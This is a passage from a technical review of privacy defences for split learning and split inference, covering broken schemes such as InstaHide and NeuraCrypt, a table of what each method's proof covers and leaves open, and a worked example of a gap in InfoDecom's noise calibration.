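Such schemes have a poor record. Attackers broke InstaHide, and Maeng and colleagues point to other examples, including NeuraCrypt, which encoded training data with a secret neural network and was broken in the year of its release. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025) reviews and classifies the attacks on split learning. *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning* (Gawron and Stubbings, 2022) applies one of them to a device that trains its layers with a standard differentially private optimiser. The server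 steers the device's layers towards producing embeddings that the server can invert. The optimiser adds noise to the updates to those layers, but not to the embeddings sent to the server.

Designers still often rely on tests alone. *DiffusedSplitFed* (November 2026), a defence for training on medical images, outperformed many settings of plain Gaussian noise. Its developers did no privacy-budget accounting and say the comparison does not show that their method beats calibrated differential privacy.

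The table lists what the designers of each method proved.

| Method | What the proof covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shredder | Learned noise balances leakage against accuracy if all embedding entries and noise values are independent Laplace draws | Real embeddings, and noise in a saved order |
| Adaptive Noise Injection | No attribute leaks more bits than the whole input does | How many bits the whole input leaks |
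| InfoDecom | A minimum error for unbiased attackers | Attackers who use a prior |
| Split inference by Maeng and colleagues | A minimum average squared error for any attacker | Individual people, and attackers whose prior is better than the designer's estimate |
| Scaling and masking by Xu and colleagues | The cleaned numbers are good estimates of the original embedding | Privacy |
| PAC-private text | A limit on what all the tokens together reveal about which world is real | Whether memorised text appears |

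A proven bound can still leave part of the input poorly protected. InfoDecom sets σ from the geometric mean of the encoder's amplification over all directions. If an encoder stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks another tenfold, the geometric mean is 1, so the formula gives the same σ as for an encoder that changes nothing, about 0.66 at the standard target. In the stretched direction, that noise protects the input only as well as σ = 0.066 would without the stretching, so an attacker can recover that part of the input almost exactly.
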